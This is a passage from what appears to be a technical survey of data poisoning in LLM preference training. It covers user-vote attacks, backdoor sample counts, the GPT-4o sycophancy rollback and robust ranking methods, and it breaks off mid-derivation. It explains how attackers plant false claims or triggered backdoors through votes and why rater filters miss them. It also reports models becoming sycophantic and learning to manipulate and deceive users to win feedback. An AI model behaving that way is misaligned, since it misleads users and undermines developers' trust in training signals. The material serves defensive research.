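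Attackers who see only part of the data can still choose effectively which labels to flip. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and change only a subset of the comparisons, the attack's success fell fairly slowly as the subset shrank. The tests used robots and Atari games, where promotion did not depend on a small cluster of near-identical answers. An attack that does depend on such a cluster should weaken more, because other raters would label most of it.

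## Votes from ordinary users, and whether share or number counts

Many chatbots let users vote answers up or down, and some developers retrain the model on those votes. A malicious voter has less control than someone who builds a public dataset, because the model writes every answer. But voters choose their own prompts, and nobody hires or trains them. One person's votes are usually a tiny share of the total, and that small share protects the model if an attacker needs a certain share of the data. But if a fixed number of votes is enough, a large user base gives no protection and may help the attacker go unnoticed.

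Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) described an early attack through user feedback on coding assistants in *FDI*. Users can submit corrected code as well as accept or reject suggestions, so an attacker could write the harmful output directly. Sun and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can test each new release to see whether the attack worked and adjust the next attempt.

### Planting a false claim with votes

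Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested a weaker attacker who controls only prompts and votes. The attacker writes prompts that make the model sometimes state a false claim and otherwise a truthful one, then votes for the false claim. Poisoning the reward model often failed under PPO because the language model never wrote the answers that the poisoned reward model favored. Here the attacker's prompts elicit those answers. According to a 2026 conference poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues, the model used in the experiments gave the false answer to such prompts 68% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. The poster does not report what retraining GPT-5 on the votes would do.

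The experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons. With $v=1$ for an upvote and $v=-1$ for a downvote, the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sigma\big(v\,\beta\,[h(y)-z]\big)\Big]$$

As in DPO, $h(y)$ measures how much likelier training has made the answer. The reference level $z$ measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point on that prompt. Both are zero when training begins, so the gradient of each vote's loss with respect to $h(y)$ starts at the same size, $\beta/4$.

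In the main tests, each question came with a false answer and a truthful one, and the attack succeeded if the trained model gave the false answer a higher probability. The code test had a similar format.

| Attacker's goal | Poisoned records | Success without poison | Success after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about invented animals, votes only | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51–65% |
| The same, but the attacker also writes the answers | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 97% |
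| False financial news, votes only | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code, votes only | 2,000 of 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The range in the first row covers two ways of phrasing the attacker's prompts. Guessing would score 50% on these questions, so at 51% the model no longer favored the truthful answer but did not clearly favor the false one either. The clean model's score of 34% on the financial news is high because a model this small often gets facts wrong. Accuracy on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed near 60% throughout, so a developer relying on that benchmark would not have noticed the change.

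The financial news figure needs some caution because the paper's two versions appear to disagree on how much poisoned data produced it. The 2026 revision reports 73% for 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 1%. The 2025 version also reports 73% with 10,000 clean records, but appears to do so for 1,000 poisoned ones, a rate of about 9%. Results for each setting were averaged over 240 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the number of poisoned records needed. The 2025 version also reports success rates of 75 to 87% for 250 to 1,000 poisoned records, without saying how many clean records each used.

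### What the model writes when nobody offers a choice

Few users ask a chatbot to pick between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented facts and had GPT-4o judge the answers, the answers barely changed until half of 10,000 training records were poisoned, and then only 16% showed the attacker's influence. The poster gives slightly lower figures for large amounts of training data, 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the false news.

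The two kinds of test measure different things, since a model can rank a false statement above a true one and still rarely write it, as in the BenchDoor experiments by Wu and colleagues. Hilel and colleagues also trained the models differently for the open questions, with three passes through the data at a fifth of the learning rate, because KTO could otherwise make the model collapse. Some of the gap may come from this difference in training rather than from the form of the question.

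Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers in the revised study. This is probably because the model had less to learn. A request for a short program leads to roughly the same program each time, and the insecure version differed from the safe one in a single setting. Repeating a false claim about an invented animal requires the model to produce a specific sentence it would otherwise almost never write. The code result is also more worrying in practice, since a user could copy the program without noticing the flaw.

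Replacing KTO with DPO made the attack much weaker. At the same poisoning rates and dataset sizes, the two reported success rates were 11% and 5%. The revised *LLM Hypnosis* nevertheless concludes in its abstract that the vulnerability "is not loss-specific". These figures support at most a small effect under DPO, and the study did not test PPO.

### Evidence that the number counts

Ordinary votes diluted the financial news attack only slightly. In the 2025 version, with 1,000 poisoned records, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 73% when the number of clean records rose from 2,000 to 10,000, which cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9%. Hilel and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary feedback is largely unrelated to the poisoned behavior. Votes on essays or recipes, for example, don't support or contradict a claim about interest rates.

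They did not test this explanation directly, and their setup favored it. They note that the simulated clean votes should hardly have changed the model, because those votes came from a dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it. Fresh votes from real users might counteract the poison more.

Much larger experiments on other kinds of training also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Poisoning 250 documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 documents failed. The 250 documents were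 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues then turned to supervised fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the formula they fitted was

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

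Solving this for an 80% success rate gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. The required number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so in practice it hardly grows at all. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well, so the curve is not reliable far outside the range they tested.

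*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden actions in an AI agent. The attack never reached the study's success threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. However, the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, far less than in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

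The required number of poisoned examples is therefore close to constant as a dataset grows, but it varies widely between attacks and depends on training settings. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate of GPT-3.5 to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant more complex agent behavior through pretraining. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training. Even the lower rate is three times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish.

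### Evidence that the share counts

The main evidence from preference training that share counts is Rando and Tramèr's finding that two PPO passes with 3% of the data poisoned worked less well than one pass with 5% poisoned. But the dataset was the same size in both cases, so the 5% attack also had more distinct poisoned comparisons. The finding therefore doesn't settle the question, since the result would have been the same if an attack needed a certain number of distinct poisoned comparisons.

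The linear theory more directly supports the view that share counts, because the number of comparisons an attacker must inject or flip grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. But the number grows this way only if the added honest comparisons are about the subject the attacker is targeting.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared linear classifiers with ones that learn their own features. They asked how strong a trigger must be, meaning how large a pattern the attacker adds to an input, when the attacker controls a share $\pi$ of one class of training examples. For a fixed success rate, the required strength $\alpha$ follows

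$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{ (linear)},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{ (feature learning)}$$

An attacker whose share falls by a factor of 100 needs a trigger 10 times as strong against the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong against the feature learner. A smaller share still makes the attack harder, but by much less than linear theory predicts, so security estimates based on linear models may be too optimistic. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show whether a fixed number of examples would be enough. It also describes trigger attacks on classifiers, whereas a voter who wants to spread a false claim doesn't use a trigger.

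Dilution also has some experimental support as a defense. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tested poisoned fine-tuning data against filters and other defenses, found that mixing in clean data could weaken the attack. But the developer needs enough clean data they can trust, which is hard to get from anonymous users.

### Which clean data matters

These results conflict less once clean data about the attacker's subject is separated from clean data about everything else. Let $b$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behavior, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose that $k$ poisoned records pull $b$ toward 1, and $m$ honest records about the same subject pull it toward 0. The starting model also resists change, as if it contained another $\lambda$ honest records. Minimizing the squared errors

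$$k(1-b)^2+m\,b^2+\lambda\,b^2 \qquad\text{gives}\qquad b=\frac{k}{k+m+\lambda}$$

The formula does not include clean data on other subjects. If honest records on the attacker's subject are rare, $m$ is small and $b$ depends on $k$, the number of the attacker's records. If honest records are common, $\lambda$ hardly matters and $b$ is close to $k/(k+m)$, the attacker's share of the records on that subject.

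With $\lambda=100$ and 100 malicious votes, $b$ is 0.5 on a subject that no honest user raises, whether the company collects two thousand votes or two million. If 1% of all votes concern the subject, $b$ is 0.45 with two thousand votes and 0.005 with two million. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why an obscure or made-up subject is easier to attack than a popular one. Hilel and colleagues' invented animals are an extreme case, since no clean record could contradict claims about them. People do ask about the Federal Reserve, but the experiment mixed in general-purpose feedback rather than a growing supply of honest votes on central banking.

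Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments leave a similar gap, because they do not measure the effect of adding more refusals as the dataset grows. In each poisoned example, the model complied with a harmful request containing the trigger. For each of these, the researchers added one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. Only the rest of the clean data, which was unrelated to harmful requests, grew a hundredfold. A company that enlarged its whole dataset would also add refusals.

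A separate experiment by the same group suggests that a few relevant examples can weaken a backdoor more than many irrelevant ones. The group planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 that made it switch from English to German, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Further training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers made the backdoor much less effective, and at least 100 brought its success rate below 30%. The developer had to know what bad behavior to correct, but not what triggered it. The order of the training data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning on Llama, 100,000 later examples of ordinary harmless instructions reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, but the same kind of data had little effect when mixed in with the poisoned examples. A chatbot that keeps learning from new votes might therefore lose an old backdoor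 unless the attacker keeps voting.

The simple formula leaves out one way that clean data can help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the same name, and none of the lists contained German. The tuned model never answered in German. But when they mixed 100,000 ordinary number lists, whose prompts lacked the name, into the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time on new prompts with the name and never on control prompts without it.

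Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression in which the task and the trigger are separate causes. In poisoned data alone, the two always occur together, so the model can link the German to the task of listing numbers, which has no effect on later conversations. In the clean lists, the task appears without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data was available, so neither share nor number alone predicts the result.

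The same mechanism could work against a malicious voter. The attacker's prompts look unusual, so the model might learn from ordinary votes to make the false claim only in response to similar prompts. This may be one reason answers to open questions changed so little. According to the poster, benign feedback instead helps the poisoned behavior generalize. Clarke and colleagues' experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly with a fixed trigger, so they can't show which effect is stronger when a model learns from votes.

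### When honest votes changed ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

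OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail on the update. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the votes probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It reports no malicious voting.

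How much weight the votes carried is not public. It was enough to help change a deployed model's behavior, but that does not mean it was large. Suppose votes have a weight $w$ in the total reward and the primary signal has the remaining $1-w$. If votes score a flattering answer higher than a frank one by $g$, and the primary signal scores it lower by $d$, the flattering answer earns the higher total reward when

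$$w\,g>(1-w)\,d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>\frac{d}{d+g}$$

If the votes reward flattery nine times as strongly as the primary signal penalizes it, giving the votes any weight above 10% makes the combined reward favor flattery. If the primary signal neither rewards nor penalizes flattery, almost any weight is enough. Training then magnifies the difference, as it does with a poisoned reward model. OpenAI's account fits this kind of explanation, since OpenAI blamed the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

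OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy before release. The company gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The results were positive, but a model trained to win votes should do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions. A trial with a small group of users would be even less likely to catch a false claim about an obscure subject, because few of them would ask about it.

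Even without malicious voters, training on votes can also produce worse behavior than flattery. In experiments with simulated users, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* found that models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive people to earn positive feedback. They did so even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics. Those users voted sincerely, so the 2% figure does not measure how many hostile voters a system can tolerate.

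The sycophancy episode is also weak evidence about small groups of attackers. Many people like agreeable answers, so a large part of the user base probably pushed the model in the same direction on every subject. A few hundred coordinated votes would hardly change an average across so many users. They might dominate the votes on a narrow subject, but OpenAI used votes as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model must produce an answer before training can reinforce it. Hilel and colleagues trained directly on answers elicited by the attacker's prompts and did not test whether the attack would work under this requirement.

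## Rater pools with known limits: one half, and below it with trusted checks

Unlike experiments, some theorems about pools of raters give limits that hold against every attacker, even if the malicious raters collude, know the algorithm and answer however they like. The percentages of malicious or reliable people below are shares of raters. The methods also track who gave each judgment, which the usual reward model loss ignores.

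### Scores from a random walk

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies raters who compare items from a fixed list. In computer science, "Byzantine" participants are those who may behave in any way. Each item $i$ has a hidden weight $w_i$, and an honest rater prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with $w=e^r$.

*Rank Centrality* (2012) introduced a standard method for recovering the weights. Imagine someone who walks from item to item. From item $i$, the walker moves to item $j$ with probability

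$$P_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{d}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of votes on that pair that favored $j$, and $d$ is the largest number of opponents any item has. Otherwise the walker stays put. The walk drifts toward items that win, and an item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

With honest votes, these shares match the true weights. If the walker's time at each item is proportional to its weight, moves from $i$ to $j$ are exactly as frequent as moves back, since

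$$w_i\cdot\frac{w_j}{w_i+w_j}=w_j\cdot\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}$$

so the shares stay where they are. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) shows that no other set of shares has this stability as long as the comparisons connect all the items. Real votes are a noisy version of these probabilities, and the noise averages out as more raters vote on each pair.

Malicious votes don't average out. If honest raters prefer item A to item B 75% of the time, a random walk over the votes spends 75% of its time at A, so A scores three times as high as B. If 10% of the raters always pick B, A's share of the votes falls to 67.5%, and A scores only about 2.1 times as high. Collecting more votes from the same pool would only make the estimate of that 67.5% more precise.

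Datar and colleagues proved that this happens with long lists too. In their proof, malicious raters always vote for the worse item of a pair. For some sets of true weights, the relative error of the scores then stays above a constant times the malicious share, however many votes the method collects. In the limit of a long list, that constant is at most about 0.004, so the proven minimum error with 30% malicious raters is only about 0.1%. The errors in the paper's simulations were much larger. In one simulation, malicious raters all voted according to the same arbitrary ranking. As the number of items and the number of votes per pair increased together from 50 to 250, Rank Centrality's relative error stayed at 14% with 10% malicious raters and at about 27% with 20%.

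### Dropping raters who deviate together

The repair, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, removes some raters' votes before the walk begins. It does the following for each item:

1. It picks a group of raters at random and has every one of them compare the item with the same set of opponents.
2. It splits the opponents into two sets and calculates, for each rater, the votes for the item against one set minus the votes against the other. It repeats this for every possible split.
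3. For each split, it takes the median rater's result as normal and marks the raters who are far from it.
4. If only a few raters stand out on a split, it keeps them, because honest raters sometimes stand out by chance and a few people can't do much harm. If more stand out, it drops them all.
5. It uses the remaining votes to calculate the walker's moves from that item.

The median is trustworthy because more than half of the raters are honest and nearly all honest raters get similar results. Suppose honest raters prefer an item to each of 100 opponents with probability 0.7. An honest rater will pick it about 70 times, give or take 5, while someone who always votes against it will pick it 0 times. A more careful attacker could pick it against all of the first 50 opponents and only 20 of the others. The total would still be 70, but an honest rater would have picked the item only about 35 times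 against the first 50. The method checks every split of the opponents to detect such differences.

A malicious rater who votes much like an honest one can survive the filter, but does little damage. Datar and colleagues don't try to identify every malicious rater, arguing that doing so might also discard useful votes from people whose bad votes hardly affect the scores. They prove that, with high probability, the filter removes at least three malicious raters for every honest one.

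The number of splits doubles with each added opponent, so 100 opponents would have about $10^{30}$ splits. A faster version sorts the opponents into small groups and checks the splits within each group.

Tracking raters across comparisons helps a lot on contested questions. When honest raters pick the more popular answer only 60% of the time, a simple majority vote fails once a sixth of all raters always pick the less popular one. On a single comparison, nobody can tell such a rater from an honest person in the 40% minority. Over ten similar comparisons, an honest rater has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the less popular answer every time.

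### How close to one half

The guarantee for the faster version covers any malicious share strictly below one half. If $n$ is the number of items, $k$ the number of votes on each pair, and $b$ the ratio of the largest true weight to the smallest, then with high probability the relative error is at most $480\,b^{5/2}$ times the larger of $(\log n)/k$ and $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/(\log n)}$. This bound shrinks to zero as $n$ and $k$ grow. The proof requires more votes per pair as the malicious share approaches one half. If the share is $(1-\epsilon)/2$, the minimum grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Going from 40% malicious raters to 49% reduces $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.02, so the proof requires 100 times as many votes.

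The bound is too loose to be useful for lists of realistic size. With a billion items, the bound on relative error is still above 180, while giving every item the same score would keep that error below 1. Datar and colleagues also calculate that, with the cutoffs used in the proof, the filter would never drop a rater if the list had fewer than about $10^{21}$ items. Their simulations use stricter cutoffs, which drop more raters, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

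That version worked well. The table shows the approximate percentage of pairs each method ordered correctly with 200 items, 100 votes per pair and 30% malicious raters. The percentages are converted from the paper's correlation figures.

| What the malicious raters did | Rank Centrality | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Always picked the worse item | 58% | 98% |
| All followed one arbitrary ranking | 78% | 90% |
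| Picked the worse item half the time and otherwise voted honestly | 92% | 98% |
| Formed an honest opinion and reported the opposite | 97% | 98% |

Malicious raters did the most damage to Rank Centrality when they always picked the worse item, but this attack was the easiest to filter out. Voting according to a shared ranking worked best against the filter, perhaps because many of those votes agree with honest ones.

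The filter helped less with real preferences. In a dataset of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, Datar and colleagues made 20% of the raters malicious. When the malicious raters reversed the true ranking, the filter raised the percentage of pairs in the right order from 69% to 76%. When they followed an arbitrary ranking, it lowered the percentage from about 85% to 83%. The test favored Rank Centrality, because the researchers had used it to define the true scores. Half of the sushi also had similar scores, so even small errors in the scores could reverse their order.

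### Why no method works at one half

Suppose 100 raters vote on a list of red and blue items. In one world, the red items are better. Raters 1 to 50 are honest, and raters 51 to 100 are malicious and vote exactly as honest raters would if the blue items were better. In the other world, the blue items are better. Raters 51 to 100 are honest, and raters 1 to 50 are malicious and vote as if the red items were better.

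The votes follow the same pattern in both worlds, with the first 50 raters favoring red and the other 50 favoring blue. A ranking method uses only the votes, so it must put red on top equally often in both worlds. It therefore can't be right more than half the time in both, because that would require putting red on top more than half the time in the first world and blue on top more than half the time in the second.

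Having more than 50 malicious raters only makes things worse. The extra ones can give a fixed answer to every question, and even if the method knew to ignore them, the remaining raters would still split evenly. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because they repeat the same pattern. Datar and colleagues use the same argument about scores in their formal proof. It means that no method can guarantee a good result for every set of true weights. An attacker with half of the pool can still fail, since malicious raters who vote at random would leave the honest signal intact.

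The limit also applies to accounts, not people. If one person can open as many accounts as there are honest raters, that person alone can create the two worlds.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) gives nearly the same limit for workers who label data. Its method estimates each honest worker's error rate even if almost half of the workers collude. To tolerate a colluding majority, a method needs information that the attacker can't imitate.

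### Finding a reliable minority

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) suggested in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that this kind of symmetry might be the only real obstacle. If half of the data is false, a method may still narrow the possibilities to two answers, and a little trusted data can then show which is right.

The same three researchers, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, had applied this idea to raters in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016). In their setting, a manager wants to find the best items in a long list. A share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, but the manager doesn't know which ones, and the others may do anything. The manager can also rate a few items personally.

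Reliable raters broadly agree about which items are best, so if the manager could sort all the raters into groups with similar opinions, the reliable ones would form a group containing at least a share $\alpha$ of the pool. Malicious raters can form groups of the same size, but the pool can contain at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups that large, or ten if $\alpha$ is 10%. The manager rates some randomly chosen items and picks the group whose opinions best match those ratings.

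The manager's ratings are essential when the reliable raters are not a majority. If only 10% of raters are reliable, the attacker could divide the other 90% into nine groups, each of which copies the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but shuffles which items get which ratings. The votes alone would then fit ten different accounts of which items are good.

Sorting the raters is difficult because two people who each rate a few items from a long list will probably have none in common. The algorithm therefore fills in the gaps by looking for a table that marks each rater's likely favorites and fits the ratings they gave. A penalty favors tables in which many rows are alike. Each row is limited to a certain number of favorites so that a spammer can't gain influence by giving half the list the highest rating. The algorithm then checks each row against the manager's ratings, averages the rows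 that match best, and turns the average into a list of chosen items.

### What a smaller honest share costs

Suppose the manager wants the best fraction $\beta$ of the items and will accept an average quality up to $\epsilon$ below the true best, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many raters as items, the theorem guarantees success with 99% probability when the numbers of ratings are at least some constant times

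$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}\ \text{ per rater}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}\ \text{ by the manager}$$

Neither the work per rater nor the manager's work grows with the length of the list, but the work per rater grows quickly as the reliable share falls. Going from 50% reliable raters to 10% makes $\alpha$ five times smaller and multiplies the bound on each rater's work by $5^3=125$. The manager's work rises by only about 30% for the best tenth of the items and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1.

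The theorem can't be used to calculate how many ratings are needed, because its constants are unknown. If they were 1, the same example would take 800,000 ratings per rater with 50% of raters reliable and 100 million with 10%, plus 5,000 to 7,000 ratings by the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bound for raters can probably be improved. With a formula they say one might hope for, the drop from 50% to 10% would only about triple the raters' work in this example. The manager's bound is already close to the minimum, so improving it wouldn't reduce the manager's work much.

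A later result shows how much each additional judgment by the same person can be worth. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, considered yes-or-no questions about a fixed list of items, with each rater judging $r$ of them at random. Let $p$ be the probability that a reliable rater answers correctly. Given the true answers for a small number of items, a method can recover nearly all the others as long as the malicious share is below

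$$1-\frac{1}{(2p)^r}$$

With one judgment per rater, this is the threshold for a simple majority vote given at the start. It rises quickly with more judgments.

| Judgments per rater | $p=1$ | $p=0.75$ | $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 97% | 87% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

There are $2^r$ ways to answer $r$ yes-or-no questions. Below the threshold, reliable raters alone make the correct combination of answers more common than average. Some other combination is therefore less common than average, and the method can rule it out. At the threshold, malicious raters can make all combinations equally common, so the votes contain no information.

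The method requires many people to judge every possible set of $r$ items, so the number of raters has to grow as $n^r$, where $n$ is the number of items. For 1,000 items, that is on the order of a million raters with two judgments each and $10^{30}$ with ten. The table shows what would be possible with unlimited raters, which is far from what a company with 40 contractors could achieve.

The trusted information can also come from a person. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use patterns of agreement to split annotators into two groups, and then need either one trusted annotator or an honest majority to tell which group is honest. For questions with two possible answers, they say the method could in principle work with only five honest annotators, however many adversaries there are. But they assume that the adversaries don't see the honest answers.

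### Overlapping assignments

All these methods judge raters by comparing their answers, so the raters' work has to overlap. Byzantine Spectral Ranking relies on overlap most directly, because a whole group of raters must compare an item with the same opponents. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues needs less overlap. Two given raters may share no items, but many raters still have to rate each item. If there are more items than raters, the work required of each rater grows in proportion.

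Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, worked out how the pattern of overlap limits a method of this kind. Their algorithm estimates how skilled each worker is from how often pairs of workers agree on shared tasks, and discards the most extreme estimates at every step. When few pairs of workers share tasks and those pairs are random, the guarantee eventually fails for any fixed share of adversaries as the pool grows. The share it can tolerate is about

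$$\frac{1}{2\log\log n}$$

for $n$ workers. This falls so slowly that it is still about 16% for ten billion workers.

It also matters which workers share tasks. Suppose a company has two teams, and only one person has shared tasks with both. Ma and Olshevsky's condition then can't guarantee the right result with even one malicious worker, because that worker might be the only link between the teams. In their experiments on several large datasets, though, the algorithm coped with around half of the workers being corrupted. They also report that Kleindessner and Awasthi's limit of nearly one half requires dense assignments, in which most workers do most of the tasks.

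A dataset like Anthropic's has only one rater per comparison, so it has none of this overlap. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, point out that if a single random person labels each example, the problem becomes one that nobody had solved efficiently in general, even for very simple rules. A developer with such data can use a training loss that tolerates some false labels without knowing who gave them, but can't find malicious raters by comparing different raters' answers to the same question.

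### Independent mistakes and shared opinions

The theorems also assume that honest raters make independent mistakes. If they tend to make the same ones, additional raters provide less information than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine AI models that judged 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth

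$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the same formula, a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

People can share biases too, though their correlations may be smaller or larger. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that common working conditions can push distressed raters' judgments in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the bias. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. If most raters shared such a bias, a filter based on agreement would make the problem worse, because it would flag the raters without the bias. *JABER* (2026), a quality control method for data labeled by people and AI models, therefore treats agreement as evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias, and keeps both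 possibilities open as it collects more judgments.

Honest raters also have to agree broadly about what is good. Datar and colleagues assume that all honest raters vote according to one set of weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says the standard preference model for RLHF makes the same assumption, although real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. The filter could treat an honest minority with different values as a group of colluding attackers. Discarding inconsistent raters can have a similar effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined a dataset of harm judgments in which the less consistent raters were also more permissive, so removing them would make the labels stricter even if nobody was malicious.

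Steinhardt and colleagues assume weaker agreement between reliable raters and the manager. Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they tend to give higher ratings to items the manager thinks are clearly better. But if the true ratings are all 0 or 1 and reliable raters match them only 60% of the time, the theorem's bound on lost quality is three times as large as with perfect raters. Bringing the bound back down takes $3^4=81$ times as many ratings per person.

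In Meister and Valiant's theorem, a "reliable" rater must also agree with the manager. If honest people fall into two camps, the manager's checks will favor the camp that shares the manager's views. Meister and Valiant present this as an advantage, since a company could use a few answers from students to recover all students' opinions from a mixed survey. For a chatbot meant to serve the public, the checks protect the developer's standards, which may not be what most honest raters want. Some questions may not have a shared standard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, found that some preferences were ill-defined or not universal even when annotators had structured instructions.

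### Fixed lists and new prompts

Both main theorems are about a fixed list of items that many people judge. Public leaderboards for language models come close to this, since they use the Bradley–Terry model to rank a set of models from people's votes on pairs of answers (*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, 2026). A reward model, however, has to score new answers to new prompts. Finding the best items in the training data would help, but the theorems don't show that a network trained on those items will score new ones correctly.

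Awasthi and colleagues proved that if a share $\alpha$ of the labelers is perfect, their algorithm can learn a rule that is accurate on new examples with at most $2/\alpha$ trusted answers, or 20 when 10% of the labelers are perfect. With about 40% perfect labelers, one trusted answer is enough. Each person labels only a few examples. But the result requires some labelers who are never wrong, and the contractors who trained OpenAI's early chat models agreed with each other only 73% of the time. When honest labelers are good but imperfect, the paper shows how to identify them only if they make up at least half of the pool and the bad ones are clearly worse.

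### Prompts that only the attacker sees

Neither main theorem rules out a backdoor, even if malicious raters are a small minority of the pool, because only the attacker judges the prompts that contain the trigger. A filter that compares each rater with the median would find nothing unusual, since the median rater on those prompts is the attacker. The theorems exclude this situation by assuming that the developer assigns items to raters at random.

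Trusted checks don't solve the problem either, because the attacker can judge every ordinary prompt honestly and so belong to the reliable group. If 0.5% of the prompts contain the trigger, a manager who checks 100 at random has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Even if the manager sees one and notices the false judgment, this corrects only that item, and the attacker's other answers still look reliable.

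The guarantees also concern average quality, which a rare failure hardly changes. If the manager selects 1,000 items and allows an average loss of 0.01, ten could be as bad as possible. Awasthi and colleagues likewise measure errors on a fixed mix of examples. If that mix contains almost no triggered prompts, a rule can get all of them wrong and still count as accurate. After release, however, the attacker can use the trigger as often as they like.

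## Training methods that bound the damage from corrupted comparisons

Even when only one rater judged each comparison, a developer can reduce the damage from false labels by changing how the model learns from the comparisons. Most such methods ignore who gave each judgment and assume something about the false labels, such as how many there are or how evenly they are spread over the data.

### Correcting for random flips

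Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips every label independently with the same known probability $\varepsilon$. Let $L(A)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a record with answer A as the winner, and $L(B)$ the loss for the same record with B as the winner. When the record names A, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L(A)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A)-\varepsilon\,L(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

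Suppose the rater really chose A. The record names A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is
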